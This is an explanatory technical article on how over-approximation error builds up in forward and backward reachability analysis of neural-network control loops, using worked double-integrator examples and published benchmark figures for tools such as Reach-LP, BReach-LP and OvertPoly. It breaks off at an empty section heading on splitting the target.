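# Error growth in forward and backward reachability for neural control loops

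## What do forward and backward reachability compute?

A neural control loop is a physical system whose control input comes from a neural network. Researchers also call these systems neural feedback loops or neural feedback systems. At each time step, the network takes in the system's state, such as a robot's position and velocity, and outputs a command, such as an acceleration. The system moves, and the cycle repeats. Engineers have trained such networks to make legged robots walk over rough ground and to steady a quadrotor after a violent manoeuvre. Standard training does not guarantee that the system will avoid an obstacle, and small changes in a network's input can produce large, unwelcome changes in its output.

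Simulating the loop from many starting points can expose failures but cannot rule them out, because some starting points always remain untested. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) note in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry still relies on this kind of sampling because it scales well. Reachability analysis can rule out failures by working with whole sets of states instead of single trajectories. It works either forward from the states where the system starts or backward from the states it must never enter.

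### The loop and its standard test case

Most of the methods treat time as a series of discrete steps. In the linear case one step is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B π(x(t)) + c

where x(t) is the vector of state variables, π is the network, and the matrices A and B and the vector c describe the physics, which the analyst knows. Only the physics is linear; the network is not, so neither is the loop as a whole. In the general, nonlinear form the step is x(t+1) = p(x(t), u(t)) with u(t) = π(x(t)), where p may contain products, sines or cosines. For both forms, f(x) will stand for one full step of the loop, network included, so that x(t+1) = f(x(t)).

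The network is a stack of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies an activation function to every entry. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer only multiplies and adds.

To turn this into a safety question, we need an initial set X₀ of possible starting states, an unsafe set (such as the region an obstacle occupies), and a horizon τ, the number of steps the proof must cover.

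The most common test case is the double integrator, a mass on a line whose acceleration is the control. Its state is (position, velocity), one step lasts one second, and

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], B = [0.5, 1], c = 0.

The new position is the old position plus the old velocity plus half the control, and the new velocity is the old velocity plus the control. A mass at rest at position 3 that receives a control of −1 is at position 2.5 one second later, with velocity −1.

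The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons and 51 weights and biases. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, trained it on 2,420 pairs of states and controls to imitate a model predictive controller, a conventional controller that solves a new planning problem at every step. That controller planned ten steps ahead and kept the control between −1 and 1. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, reused the same network for backward analysis, so the double integrator is one of the few loops with published error figures in both directions. It is a toy problem, but because it has only two dimensions, one can draw the sets and sample densely enough to know the true ones quite well.

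### Three sets

The forward reachable set F(t) holds every state the loop can be in after exactly t steps:

F(0) = X₀, F(t+1) = { f(x) : x ∈ F(t) }.

The backprojection set P(−t) holds every state from which the loop, under its own network, enters the unsafe set after exactly t steps:

P(0) = the unsafe set, P(−t−1) = { x : f(x) ∈ P(−t) }.

A backward analysis starts from the target set. In safety proofs, this is the unsafe set, but the same recursion works when the target is a goal that the system should reach.

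The backreachable set Q(−t) drops the network and asks only whether some allowed control would lead to the target. With U for the set of controls that the actuators permit,

Q(0) = the unsafe set, Q(−t−1) = { x : p(x, u) ∈ Q(−t) for some u ∈ U }.

As long as the network's output stays within U, every backprojection set lies inside the corresponding backreachable set, which can be much larger. For example, take the double integrator with the single state (0, 0) as the target and controls from −1 to 1. The one-step backreachable set is the line segment from (−0.5, 1) to (0.5, −1), and each state on it has exactly one control that brings the mass to rest at the origin. The backprojection set contains only the states on the segment where the network outputs that control. If the network output zero along the whole segment, the backprojection set would contain only the origin.

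Terminology varies between papers. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, use "backward reachable set" for the set of states that lead to the target under the network, called a backprojection set above.

### Two safety tests

The forward test passes if no forward set touches the unsafe set:

F(t) ∩ unsafe set = ∅ for every t = 0, …, τ.

The backward test passes if no backprojection set touches the initial set:

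P(−t) ∩ X₀ = ∅ for every t = 0, …, τ.

Either test alone is enough to show that the loop avoids the unsafe set over the horizon, and with exact sets under one fixed model the two must agree. Every t needs checking because each set refers to an exact number of steps. If a trajectory hits the obstacle at step 3 and has left it by step 4, the collision may be detectable only from F(3) and P(−3). Neither test covers what happens between steps, so a mass moving at one unit per second can cross an unsafe strip half a unit wide without being detected.

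Each forward set is computed for one initial set and each backprojection set for one target, so Everett and colleagues suggest choosing between the methods by whether the initial set or the target is known in advance, and which of them changes often. For a fixed obstacle and a robot that may start anywhere, one backward computation can be reused for many starting regions.

Computing exact sets is impractical for all but small networks, so both tests use approximations, which must contain every state in the exact set. If a set containing all of F(t) misses the unsafe region, then F(t) misses it too, and the proof holds for the real loop. A set that omits part of F(t), such as the states visited in a simulation, can't prove safety because the missing states could be the ones that crash. Likewise, if a backward set omits some states leading to the obstacle, it could miss the initial set even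 though a real collision course starts inside the initial set.

For goals, by contrast, the backward set must be an under-approximation, containing only states from which the loop is sure to reach the goal. Everett and colleagues computed such sets, and Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, adapted some of the steps to produce over-approximations for obstacles. The goal version keeps a state if *all* controls the network might output lead to the target, while the obstacle version keeps it if *at least one* does. Random disturbances such as wind create a similar split even when the network is known exactly. Akinwande and colleagues therefore define one set of states that must reach the target whatever the disturbance, for goals, and another of states that may reach it, for obstacles.

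Because both tests use over-approximations, a pass proves that the loop is safe, but a failure can mean either that the loop is unsafe or only that the states added by over-approximation caused the test to fail. This excess is called conservatism. If it grows with every step, a safe loop becomes impossible to certify beyond some horizon.

### Why a network cannot simply be run backward

Without a network, switching from forward to backward reachability is little more than a change of variables. For the double integrator, given the new state and the control u, the old velocity is the new velocity minus u, and the old position is the new position minus the new velocity plus 0.5u. With a network, u depends on the unknown old state, so finding that state would require working back through the network from its output to its input.

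Passing a set backward through a neural network is difficult for two reasons. First, ReLU sends every negative input to zero, so an output of zero could have come from any negative input, and a set passed backward through the neuron can become unbounded in a single step. Leaky ReLU avoids this by letting a small fraction of each negative input through. Second, weight matrices are often not invertible, which leaky ReLU doesn't fix. The last layer of the double-integrator controller, for example, turns five numbers into one, so infinitely many combinations of the five give the same control.

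Some researchers have designed networks that are invertible by construction, or have trained networks to be nearly so. Everett and colleagues and Rober and colleagues both decline to depend on this, since it would shut out most controllers that people actually train. Their way round the problem is to use the network only in its natural direction. For a linear loop, one backward step goes like this:

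1. Ignore the network. Using only the control limits, find a box that contains every state from which some allowed control leads into the target. This takes two small optimisation problems per state variable, one for the lower edge and one for the upper.
2. Bound the network's output over that box with an ordinary forward tool.
3. Among the states in the box, find those for which some control within the bounds leads into the target, and enclose them in a new, smaller box.

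The third box is an over-approximation of the backprojection set. The quality of the result hangs on the second step.

### Relaxation

Relaxation means replacing the network with simpler upper and lower bounds that hold over a stated region of inputs. For one ReLU whose input z lies in an interval [l, u] (here u is the upper end of the interval, not a control), the output is z if l ≥ 0 and zero if u ≤ 0. In both cases the ReLU is linear on the interval and needs no approximation. It needs one only when l < 0 < u, because the function has a kink at zero.

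On such an interval the tightest straight upper bound runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u):

upper(z) = u(z − l)/(u − l).

To the left of zero, where the ReLU is flat, the gap between this line and the ReLU grows as z increases. To the right of zero the gap is −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks as z increases. So the gap is largest exactly at the kink, where it equals

−ul/(u − l).

The worst error is 0.5 on [−1, 1] and 1 on [−2, 2], so it doubles when the interval doubles in width, even though the neuron is the same.

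Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains. A common rule sets α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) derives this rule by minimising the area between the upper and lower lines. The choice of α affects the total slack but not the gap at the kink, because all of these lines pass through the origin.

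Using several lower lines at once gives a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, and *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves that no convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter. The triangle's area is −lu/2, which grows from 0.5 on the first interval to 2 on the second. A tighter convex relaxation has to relax several neurons jointly, an approach that *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) also describes.

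In a whole network the intervals come from the region of states. Consider a first-layer neuron that adds position and velocity. If both lie between −0.5 and 0.5, its input lies in [−1, 1]; if both lie between −1 and 1, its input lies in [−2, 2]. A larger box also tends to put more neurons astride their kinks, and the slack from the first layer widens the intervals of the second. Tools such as CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 and which Everett and Rober both build on, combine the bounds for all neurons into two linear functions of the state,

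Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α,

valid for every x in the region (α is now a constant vector, no longer a slope). Compute them over a different region and the coefficients change.

This is why partitioning helps. Cutting [−2, 2] into [−2, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 2] makes the bounds on the ReLU exact on the outer pieces and brings the worst gap on the middle piece back to 0.5. A cut at zero would remove the error. But each neuron in a network switches along its own boundary in the state space, and a grid of boxes will rarely match all of these boundaries.

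A ReLU network can also be encoded exactly, without relaxing it, as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron that might be on or off. The double-integrator controller has ten neurons and so at most 1,024 on-off patterns, but each additional neuron doubles that maximum. Rober and colleagues use this encoding for nonlinear loops, so the network adds no error, but the piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds with which they replace the nonlinear physics do. They recompute those bounds at every step over the box around the backreachable set, because here too a smaller region gives less error.

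An error in the control passes into the state. In the double integrator, an uncertainty of 0.5 in the control becomes 0.25 in position and 0.5 in velocity one step later. If the controller were a single ReLU, these would be the worst errors from relaxing it over the input range [−1, 1], and they would double for [−2, 2]. At the next step, the forward method must relax the network over this enlarged set of states. Enclosing each set in a simple shape adds further error, called the wrapping effect.

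## Why do errors grow when sets are propagated forward?

At each step, a forward analysis takes a set that contains every state the loop could be in, computes a set that contains every state it could be in one step later, and uses the result as the input for the next step. If a set also contains states that the loop never reaches, the next calculation treats them as reachable.

The excess comes from enclosing each set in a box, from the bounds on the network, and from using a single convex set to cover trajectories that separate. In a real analysis all three occur at once, so it is easier to look at each one alone first.

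### The wrapping effect

Suppose a system with no controller rotates every state by 45 degrees about the origin at each step, and the initial set is the square whose two coordinates both run from −1 to 1. After one step, the true set is the same square standing on one corner. The smallest axis-aligned box around it has a half-width (the distance from its centre to an edge) of √2 ≈ 1.41, and it contains four triangles of states that no trajectory can reach in one step.

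If the analysis carries the box forward, the next step rotates the triangles too, and the new box has a half-width of 2. The box widens by a factor of √2 at every step. After eight steps its half-width is 16 and its area is 256 times that of the true set, which has made one full turn back to its starting position.

This also happens in loops that are stable. Take the double integrator and replace the network with the linear controller u = −Kx, where K = [0.4, 1.0]. The control is then −0.4 times the position minus the velocity, and one step of the loop multiplies the state by

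M = A − BK = [[0.8, 0.5], [−0.4, 0]].

The eigenvalues of M are 0.4 ± 0.2i, which have magnitude √0.2 ≈ 0.447. The loop therefore shrinks every state by more than half per step in the long run. A linear controller needs no relaxation, so any error must come from the boxes.

To find the next box, the analysis looks for the worst combination of position and velocity in the current one. If the current half-widths are h₁ for position and h₂ for velocity, the new ones are 0.8h₁ + 0.5h₂ and 0.4h₁. The minus sign in M has disappeared because a box contains every combination of signs. The half-widths therefore follow the matrix of absolute values, [[0.8, 0.5], [0.4, 0]], whose largest eigenvalue is exactly 1. The boxes stop shrinking while the true set keeps contracting:

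| Step | Half-widths of the box carried forward | Half-widths of the smallest box around the exact set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (1.30, 0.40) | (1.30, 0.40) |
| 2 | (1.24, 0.52) | (0.84, 0.52) |
| 3 | (1.25, 0.50) | (0.41, 0.34) |
| 4 | (1.25, 0.50) | (0.16, 0.16) |
| 5 | (1.25, 0.50) | (0.047, 0.065) |

The two columns first differ at step 2. After one step the true set is a parallelogram, and its only state at position 1.3 has velocity −0.4. A mass in that state is moving back toward the origin and will be at 0.84 one step later. The box around the parallelogram also contains the state with position 1.3 and velocity +0.4, where the mass is moving away from the origin and would reach 1.24.

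By step 5 the box has about 206 times the area of the exact enclosure. The mass stays within 0.1 of the origin from then on, but an analysis that propagates boxes forward could never prove it.

### Slack in the network's bounds

When the loop contains a network, relaxing the network adds slack to the control bounds, and the slack grows with the box. In the linear example, even a little slack makes the boxes grow. Suppose the bounds on the controller leave the control uncertain by 0.1 × (h₁ + h₂) in either direction. This adds 0.05 to each entry in the first row of the half-width matrix and 0.1 to each entry in the second, which raises the largest eigenvalue from 1 to about 1.12. The boxes then widen by about 12% a step, or nearly tenfold over 20 steps, even though the true set is still shrinking towards the origin.

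Errors can grow much faster than this in real analyses. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) includes an example with Polar, a tool that approximates the network by a polynomial plus an error interval. Between the third and fourth steps, the error interval for the network grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, and the one for the physics grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46. The example motivates a training method that makes over-approximating the network unnecessary, so it probably shows the problem at its worst. It is also only one system, but it fits the mechanism above, in which a wider set gives looser bounds, which widen the set further.

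### Trajectories that part ways

The error can be large even when the network is analyzed exactly and the sets fit better than boxes, if those sets have to be convex. Suppose a vehicle's sideways position x stays fixed for one step while the network sets its forward position y to |x|, which two ReLUs can compute exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x can start anywhere between −1 and 1, the possible positions after the step form a V.

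A convex set that contains the two tips of the V, (−1, 1) and (1, 1), must also contain the point halfway between them, (0, 1). If an obstacle were there, the safety proof would fail, even though the nearest state that any vehicle reaches is about 0.71 away. The same problem arises when a ground robot can pass an obstacle on either side.

A ReLU network is continuous, so the set reached from a connected initial set stays connected, but it can bend around an obstacle, as it does here. Cutting the initial set at x = 0 solves the problem in this example because each half of the V is a straight segment and therefore convex.

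### Reach-LP, step by step

Reach-LP, which Everett and colleagues published in its full form in December 2021, is a fast method that carries boxes (or other polytopes) forward. With boxes, one step goes as follows:

1. Start from a box with centre x̊ and half-widths ε that contains every current state.
2. Run CROWN over the box to get the two linear bounds on the network.
3. To find the upper edge of the next box for one state variable, substitute whichever bound pushes that variable higher. This is the upper bound on a control where its entry in B is positive and the lower bound where the entry is negative. The next value of the variable is then at most m·x + n, where the row vector m and the number n come from A, B, c and the bounds.
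4. Maximise m·x + n over the current box. No solver is necessary, because the answer is m·x̊ + Σ|mᵢ|εᵢ + n. The lower edge works the same way with the bounds exchanged.
5. Use the new box as the input for the next step, and run CROWN again.

The absolute values in the fourth step introduce the wrapping. For the linear controller above, both bounds equal the controller, so Reach-LP would produce exactly the middle column of the table.

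The third step distinguishes the method from simpler ones, which compute the range of controls that the network can output anywhere in the box and then let any state in the box receive any control in that range. In the linear example, the control ranges from −1.4 to 1.4 over the starting square. Letting any state receive any of these controls gives half-widths of (2.7, 2.4) after one step, instead of (1.3, 0.4), and about (104, 88) after five. A feedback controller corrects each state according to its position and velocity, and the simpler calculation ignores this dependence. Reach-LP keeps the control tied to the state within a step and loses the connection between position and velocity only when it draws the new box.

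### What the double-integrator tests measured

Everett and colleagues compared Reach-LP with *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020), the tightest practical method they knew of. Reach-SDP replaces each activation function with quadratic constraints. For a ReLU with input z and output y, one such constraint is y(y − z) = 0, because the output is either zero or equal to the input. Reach-SDP then bounds the next set by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, using the constraints on all neurons together.

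Everett and colleagues tested five steps of the double integrator with the ten-neuron network. They measured error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus one, so a perfect box has zero error. The partitioned versions cut the initial set into 16 cells, propagate each cell separately and take the union.

| Method | Error | Time (seconds) |
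|---|---|---|
| CROWN, with network and physics analysed separately | 654,556 | 0.023 |
| Reach-LP | 1,590 | 0.017 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 34 | 0.263 |
| Reach-SDP | 207 | 42.57 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 12 | 670.26 |

Without partitioning, Reach-LP was nearly eight times looser than Reach-SDP but about 2,500 times faster. (Everett and colleagues report a 4,000-fold speed-up, which doesn't match their own timings.) With partitioning, Reach-LP was about six times tighter than unpartitioned Reach-SDP and took roughly 1/160 of the time. Reach-SDP with the same partition was tighter still, but took eleven minutes. All the methods got worse as the number of steps increased.

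These errors look alarming partly because they are measured relative to the true set, which shrinks as the controller drives the mass towards the origin. Any excess width then makes the ratio very large. By the same measure, the linear example has an error of about 205 at step 5, even though it has no network and its box hardly changes size after the first step.

The linear example also shows why partitioning helps so much. If its starting square is split into 16 cells, each with half-widths of 0.25, the wrapping error scales with cell size, and the cell centres follow their true trajectories. After five steps, the box around all 16 results has half-widths of about (0.35, 0.17), and the error falls from 205 to about 19. With a network, smaller cells also tighten the relaxation. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At four cells per variable, the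 double integrator needs 16 cells and a quadrotor with six state variables needs 4,096.

The running times are for one stage of the software's development, on an Intel i7-6700K desktop processor. The earlier conference paper, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), claimed results ten times tighter than Reach-SDP in half the time. The later version added the formula in the fourth step above, which gives the same boxes as a general linear-programming solver and cut the double-integrator run from 0.229 to 0.017 seconds.

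Reach-LP also scales well. It took under 0.75 seconds on networks of up to ten hidden layers, while Reach-SDP needed more than 800 seconds for the deepest. It computed 12 steps of a six-state quadrotor with sensor noise and disturbances in 0.11 seconds, and handled a 270-state model of part of the International Space Station in about 25 seconds. Everett and colleagues report running times and plots for these two larger systems but no error values, so the results show that the method can run on them but are weaker evidence of how tight its bounds are.

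### Keeping several steps together

Everett and colleagues listed the build-up of error over many steps as an open problem. They suggested symbolic propagation, which computes the set several steps ahead in a single calculation. The usual method, concrete propagation, draws a box after every step.

For two steps, the concrete method computes a box containing every state reachable from X₀ in one step, then a second box containing every state reachable from the first in one more step. The symbolic method computes the largest and smallest values of each variable of x(2) in a single optimisation over all x(0) in X₀, with x(1) = f(x(0)) and x(2) = f(x(1)). The intermediate state x(1) is a variable in this optimisation, so it can only take values that the constraints allow. In the linear example, a five-step symbolic calculation gives the half-widths in the right-hand column, (0.047, 0.065). For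 the rotating square, a two-step symbolic calculation gives back the original square.

The optimisation now contains one copy of the network for each step. With the exact mixed-integer encoding, the double-integrator controller has at most ten yes-or-no variables per step, so a five-step problem has up to 50, with up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible combinations in theory. Solvers rule out most of these without trying them, but longer horizons still tend to be harder to solve. Only neurons whose input can be either positive or negative, usually called unstable, need a yes-or-no variable. Their number depends on the size of the initial set, the size of the network and the number of steps, as *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) points out for networks with memory.

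Symbolic propagation removes the error caused by intermediate boxes, but not the other sources of error. If the method relaxes the network instead of encoding it exactly, each copy of the network still adds slack. Bounds on nonlinear physics must also hold over some region at every step, and a region taken from a quick concrete pass includes that pass's error. The final answer is usually still a box, so it still covers the gap in a V-shaped set.

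Most tools compromise between tight sets and fast computation. At one extreme, a "one-shot" calculation covers the whole horizon at once. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes it as tighter than one-step methods but more demanding to compute. A common middle course is to calculate symbolically for a block of steps, enclose the result in a box, and start the next block from that box. *TTT* (2024) automatically chooses when to run the demanding symbolic calculations, and computed sets 20 to 70% faster than hand-tuned schedules with the same error.

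### Forward tools since Reach-LP

Reach-LP's fast formula relies on linear dynamics. For polynomial dynamics, Everett and colleagues needed a semidefinite relaxation, which gave visibly looser sets on an oscillator. Much of the later work is on nonlinear systems, where tools use either propagation methods, which push a set through the dynamics and the network, or combinatorial methods, which encode both as an optimisation problem with binary variables.

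In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the precision of the second group with something like the speed of the first. Their tool, OvertPoly, breaks the physics into functions of one variable, such as a cosine, and bounds each above and below with short straight segments. It combines these bounds over a grid of points in the state space to build a region of flat-faced pieces that contains the graph of the whole function. A mixed-integer solver then finds the extreme next states, with the ReLU network encoded exactly.

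They compared it with OVERTVerify, an earlier combinatorial tool that Sidrane and colleagues published in 2022, and with CORA, a leading propagation tool. The table gives the running time and final set volume reported in the revised paper.

| Benchmark | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2 states, 20 steps) | 1.1 s, 0.0527 | 0.73 s, 0.0524 | 0.71 s, 1.84 |
| Cruise control (6 states, 50 steps) | 12.3 s, 0.0134 | 110.9 s, 0.0132 | 4.8 s, 684,160 |
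| TORA, a cart with an actuator (4 states, 20 steps) | 562 s, 0.666 | 984 s, 0.643 | no proof, 603 |
| Unicycle car (4 states, 50 steps) | 3,941 s, 0.0000156 | 16,348 s, 0.0000098 | crashed |

CORA could still prove the cruise-control property with such a huge set because the property involves only some of the state variables. The comparison is slightly unfair to CORA, because Akinwande and colleagues estimated its volumes by sampling and, where it found a proof, ran it at the lowest precision that was enough. The volumes also don't show the size of the error, as the double-integrator figures do, because the table gives no true volumes to compare them with.

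The first three rows use concrete propagation. For the unicycle car, both combinatorial tools needed symbolic blocks of ten steps, and OvertPoly took more than an hour to cover ten seconds of driving. The initial set was only 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in steering angle and speed.

The controller can matter as much as the tool. When Akinwande and colleagues trained a new network of the same size for the cart, OvertPoly's final volume fell from 0.666 to 0.00185 and its running time fell from 562 seconds to about two seconds. Some of the drop in volume may come from a smaller true set, but the result suggests that changing the controller can make a seemingly intractable loop easy to analyze.

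They also tested how many steps a symbolic calculation could cover on a six-state model of a rotating aircraft. OVERTVerify exceeded a three-hour limit at three steps, while OvertPoly was still under it at 20. OvertPoly was less precise, however, and its sets at 20 steps were several orders of magnitude larger. Part of the reason is that it bounds products of state-dependent terms cell by cell, with looser formulas than OVERTVerify uses. On the unicycle car, a tighter formula for products cut the volume after only five steps by 56%, and Akinwande and colleagues expect the gap to widen over longer horizons. Even so, *Closing the Loop* (September 2026) describes polyhedral enclosures as the basis of the best current combinatorial solvers.

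## Do errors also grow when sets are propagated backward?

Errors also grow in backward propagation, mostly for the same reasons as in forward propagation. A backward analysis also replaces the network with looser bounds, encloses each result in a box and starts the next step from that box. The main difference is the region over which it bounds the network. A forward analysis uses the current set, but a backward analysis doesn't yet know the earlier set, so it has to start with a larger region that is certain to contain it.

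### One backward step with numbers

The basic method for linear loops is BReach-LP, which Rober and colleagues introduced in their conference paper. It relies on linear programs (LPs), optimisation problems in which the objective and all the constraints are linear and which solvers handle quickly. Take the double integrator with controls between −1 and 1, and an obstacle that covers positions from 4.5 to 5 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. BReach-LP then applies the backward step outlined earlier:

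1. Two LPs per state variable give a box around the backreachable set. Its velocities run from −1.25 to 1.25 and its positions from 3.75 to 5.75.
2. CROWN bounds the network over this box.
3. Two more LPs per state variable, with the old state and the control as unknowns, give a smaller box around the states from which some control within those bounds leads into the obstacle.
4. The new box becomes the target for the next step back.

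The box around the backreachable set has an area of 5, against 0.25 for the obstacle and 1.75 for the exact backreachable set. If the mass starts at the box's corner at position 5.75 and velocity 1.25, it ends up at position 6.5 or higher after one step under any allowed control. The later LPs discard such states, so these states do no direct harm. But CROWN has to cover them, and its bounds get looser as the region grows. The region's size depends on the assumed control limits as well as the obstacle.

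Loose bounds then include states that don't lead to the obstacle. Suppose the mass is at position 4 with velocity 1, and the network outputs −0.6. The mass moves to position 4.7 with velocity 0.4, which is too fast to count as inside the obstacle. But if the bounds at that state run from −1 to −0.5, they also permit a control of −0.9, which would take the mass to position 4.55 with velocity 0.1. That is inside the obstacle, so the LPs keep the state.

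Drawing a box around the surviving states adds more error, because the states that lead into a rectangular obstacle rarely form a rectangle. When the box becomes the next target, the following backward step includes states that lead to any part of it, even parts that never led to the obstacle.

### The wrapping effect in reverse

To see what the boxes do on their own, go back to the linear controller from the forward analysis, whose control is −0.4 times the position minus the velocity. It needs no relaxation. One step backward multiplies the state by the inverse of M,

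M⁻¹ = [[0, −2.5], [2, 4]],

and, if the control has no limits, the half-widths of the boxes follow the matrix of absolute values, [[0, 2.5], [2, 4]]. Let the target be a square around the origin with half-widths of 0.1:

| Steps before the target | Half-widths of the box carried backward | Half-widths of the smallest box around the exact set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.6) | (0.25, 0.6) |
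| 2 | (1.5, 2.9) | (1.5, 1.9) |
| 3 | (7.25, 14.6) | (4.75, 4.6) |
| 4 | (36.5, 72.9) | (11.5, 8.9) |
| 5 | (182, 365) | (22.3, 12.6) |

The exact set grows too, because this loop pulls every state towards the origin, and more states end up near it when they have more steps to get there. Its area increases fivefold with each step back. But the box grows much faster, and after five steps its area is about 237 times that of the smallest box around the exact set. For the same loop, the forward boxes were about 206 times too large after five steps.

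The excess first appears at the second step. The box one step before the target has a corner at position 0.25 and velocity 0.6. From there the mass moves to position 0.5 with velocity −0.1, well outside the target. Because the corner is in the box, the next calculation includes the state that leads to it, which has position −1.5 and velocity 2.9. No state with a velocity above 1.9 reaches the target in two steps.

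Rober and colleagues acknowledge that their BReach-LP method "tends to accrue conservativeness over the time horizon due to the wrapping effect." Each box may tightly enclose the states that lead to the box after it and still be a poor estimate of the states that end up in the obstacle.

### Making a state pass through every later set

Their remedy is a form of symbolic propagation. To find the box three steps before the obstacle, the LPs now include the states and controls of all three steps as unknowns. The state must pass through the box two steps before the obstacle, then the box one step before it, and then into the obstacle, with each step's control between the network's bounds for that step. In the linear example, this removes all the excess and gives the right-hand column of the table.

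This takes less computation than the forward symbolic calculations that encode the network exactly, because the relaxed network needs no binary variables. Adding a step makes each LP larger, but it remains an LP.

There are two versions:

- **ReBReach-LP**, from the conference paper, runs BReach-LP over the whole horizon and then makes a second pass. In the second pass it relaxes the network over the boxes it has just found, which are smaller than the backreachable boxes, and adds the constraints that link the steps. For a horizon of τ steps, n state variables and N cells per step, the number of LPs for the backprojection sets rises from 2nNτ to 2nN(2τ − 1). With five steps of the double integrator and one cell, that means 36 instead of 20.
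- **HyBReach-LP**, from the journal paper by Rober and colleagues, adds the linking constraints during the first pass and makes no second one. It still relaxes the network over the backreachable box, or over cells of it, at the step it is computing. Once it has the new box, it relaxes the network over that, and uses the resulting bounds in the LPs for all the steps further back.

Rober (2023), in *BReach-LP*, a graduate thesis at MIT, sets out four variations of the approach and proves that each is sound.

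Neither version removes the error completely, because the LPs can only require a state to pass through the computed boxes under the relaxed network, not through the true sets. Suppose the bounds on the linear controller above leave the control uncertain by 0.1 either way. From position 0.5 and velocity −0.7, the controller outputs 0.5 and the mass arrives at position 0.05 with velocity −0.2, outside the target. A control of 0.6 would bring the mass to position 0.1 with velocity −0.1, on the target's corner, so the LPs keep the state.

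One step earlier, a mass at position 1.75 with velocity −1.8 moves to exactly that state, so the LPs keep this earlier state too, even if the bounds at the earlier step are perfect. Its position is outside the exact range, which ends at 1.5, and the real loop doesn't bring it into the target two steps later. Rober and colleagues plot two such points for the actual double-integrator network. Both start five steps before the target and can reach it through the boxes, but they do not pass through the true set at each step.

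### How large the errors were

The measurements use the same double integrator, network and error formula as the forward tests: the excess area of the computed box divided by the area of the tightest box around sampled states, here the ones that reach the target. Rober and colleagues report the error for the set furthest from the target, together with the running time of their original code and of a faster version:

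| Algorithm | Final error | Original code (seconds) | Faster code (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 24.5 | 1.54 | 0.86 |
| HyBReach-LP | 4.68 | 2.24 | 0.84 |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.97 | 3.41 | 1.43 |

An error of 24.5 means that the computed box has 25.5 times the area it needs. If the excess is the same in both dimensions, each side is about five times as long as necessary, compared with about twice as long for ReBReach-LP. These figures leave out the gap between the sampled box and the true set, so even a method with zero error would include some safe states.

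The conference paper gives slightly lower errors, 21.96 for BReach-LP and 2.74 for ReBReach-LP, with running times of 1.35 and 3.38 seconds. In both papers, linking the steps removes about 88% of the error.

The faster code reuses the structure of each LP instead of rebuilding it, and skips any LP that could not enlarge the box. With these changes, HyBReach-LP takes no longer than BReach-LP, and the journal paper recommends it as the default. ReBReach-LP is still the tightest of the three, but takes about 1.7 times as long.

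It is misleading to compare these errors directly with the forward ones, most of which are much larger. In a stable loop, the true set tends to shrink going forward and grow going backward, so the same excess area gives a much larger relative error forward.

### Splitting the backreachable set

Partitioning also helps in the backward direction. The analysis splits the backreachable box into cells, computes network bounds for each cell, uses them to solve that cell's LPs, and draws one box around all the results.

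The conference paper uses uniform partitioning (a regular grid), which wastes many cells. Some are so far from the true set that no state in them can reach the target, and others are so far inside it that tightening their bounds can't move the edges of the final box.

Guided partitioning, from the journal paper, puts the cells where they matter:

1. Sample random states from the backreachable box, simulate them, and draw a box Q around the ones that reach the target. Any valid over-approximation has to contain these states, so splitting inside Q is pointless.
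2. Take the cell that extends furthest from Q. At the start, this is the whole backreachable box.
3. If the cell contains samples that reach the target, cut it so that they all end up on one side. If it has none, cut it in half.
4. Stop splitting any cell in which no state satisfies the constraints, or which has reached a minimum size.
5. Repeat until the budget of cells runs out or there is nothing left worth splitting.

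The sampling only decides where to cut, so an unlucky sample can make the analysis slower or looser but can't make the proof unsound.

On the double integrator, guided partitioning took about two seconds to reach the lowest error the method could achieve. A uniform 12 × 12 grid took five seconds and still had a higher error. Rober and colleagues found the lowest achievable error using a uniform 100 × 100 grid. It was above zero, so splitting the backreachable set more finely stops helping at some point.

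Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, trace this floor to the linking constraints. When the analysis computes the box two steps before the target, splitting the backreachable set gives tight bounds on the network for the first move, out of that box. For the second move, into the target, the LPs need bounds that hold everywhere in the box one step before the target, because the state could be anywhere in it, so the tight bounds computed cell by cell for that step no longer apply. As in the example with the control uncertainty of 0.1, slack at the second move lets in states that even an exact calculation of the first move can't exclude.

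They also tested whether the floor came only from using axis-aligned boxes. With rectangles that could rotate to fit the set, and 100 guided cells, the error still levelled off above zero.

### Splitting the target

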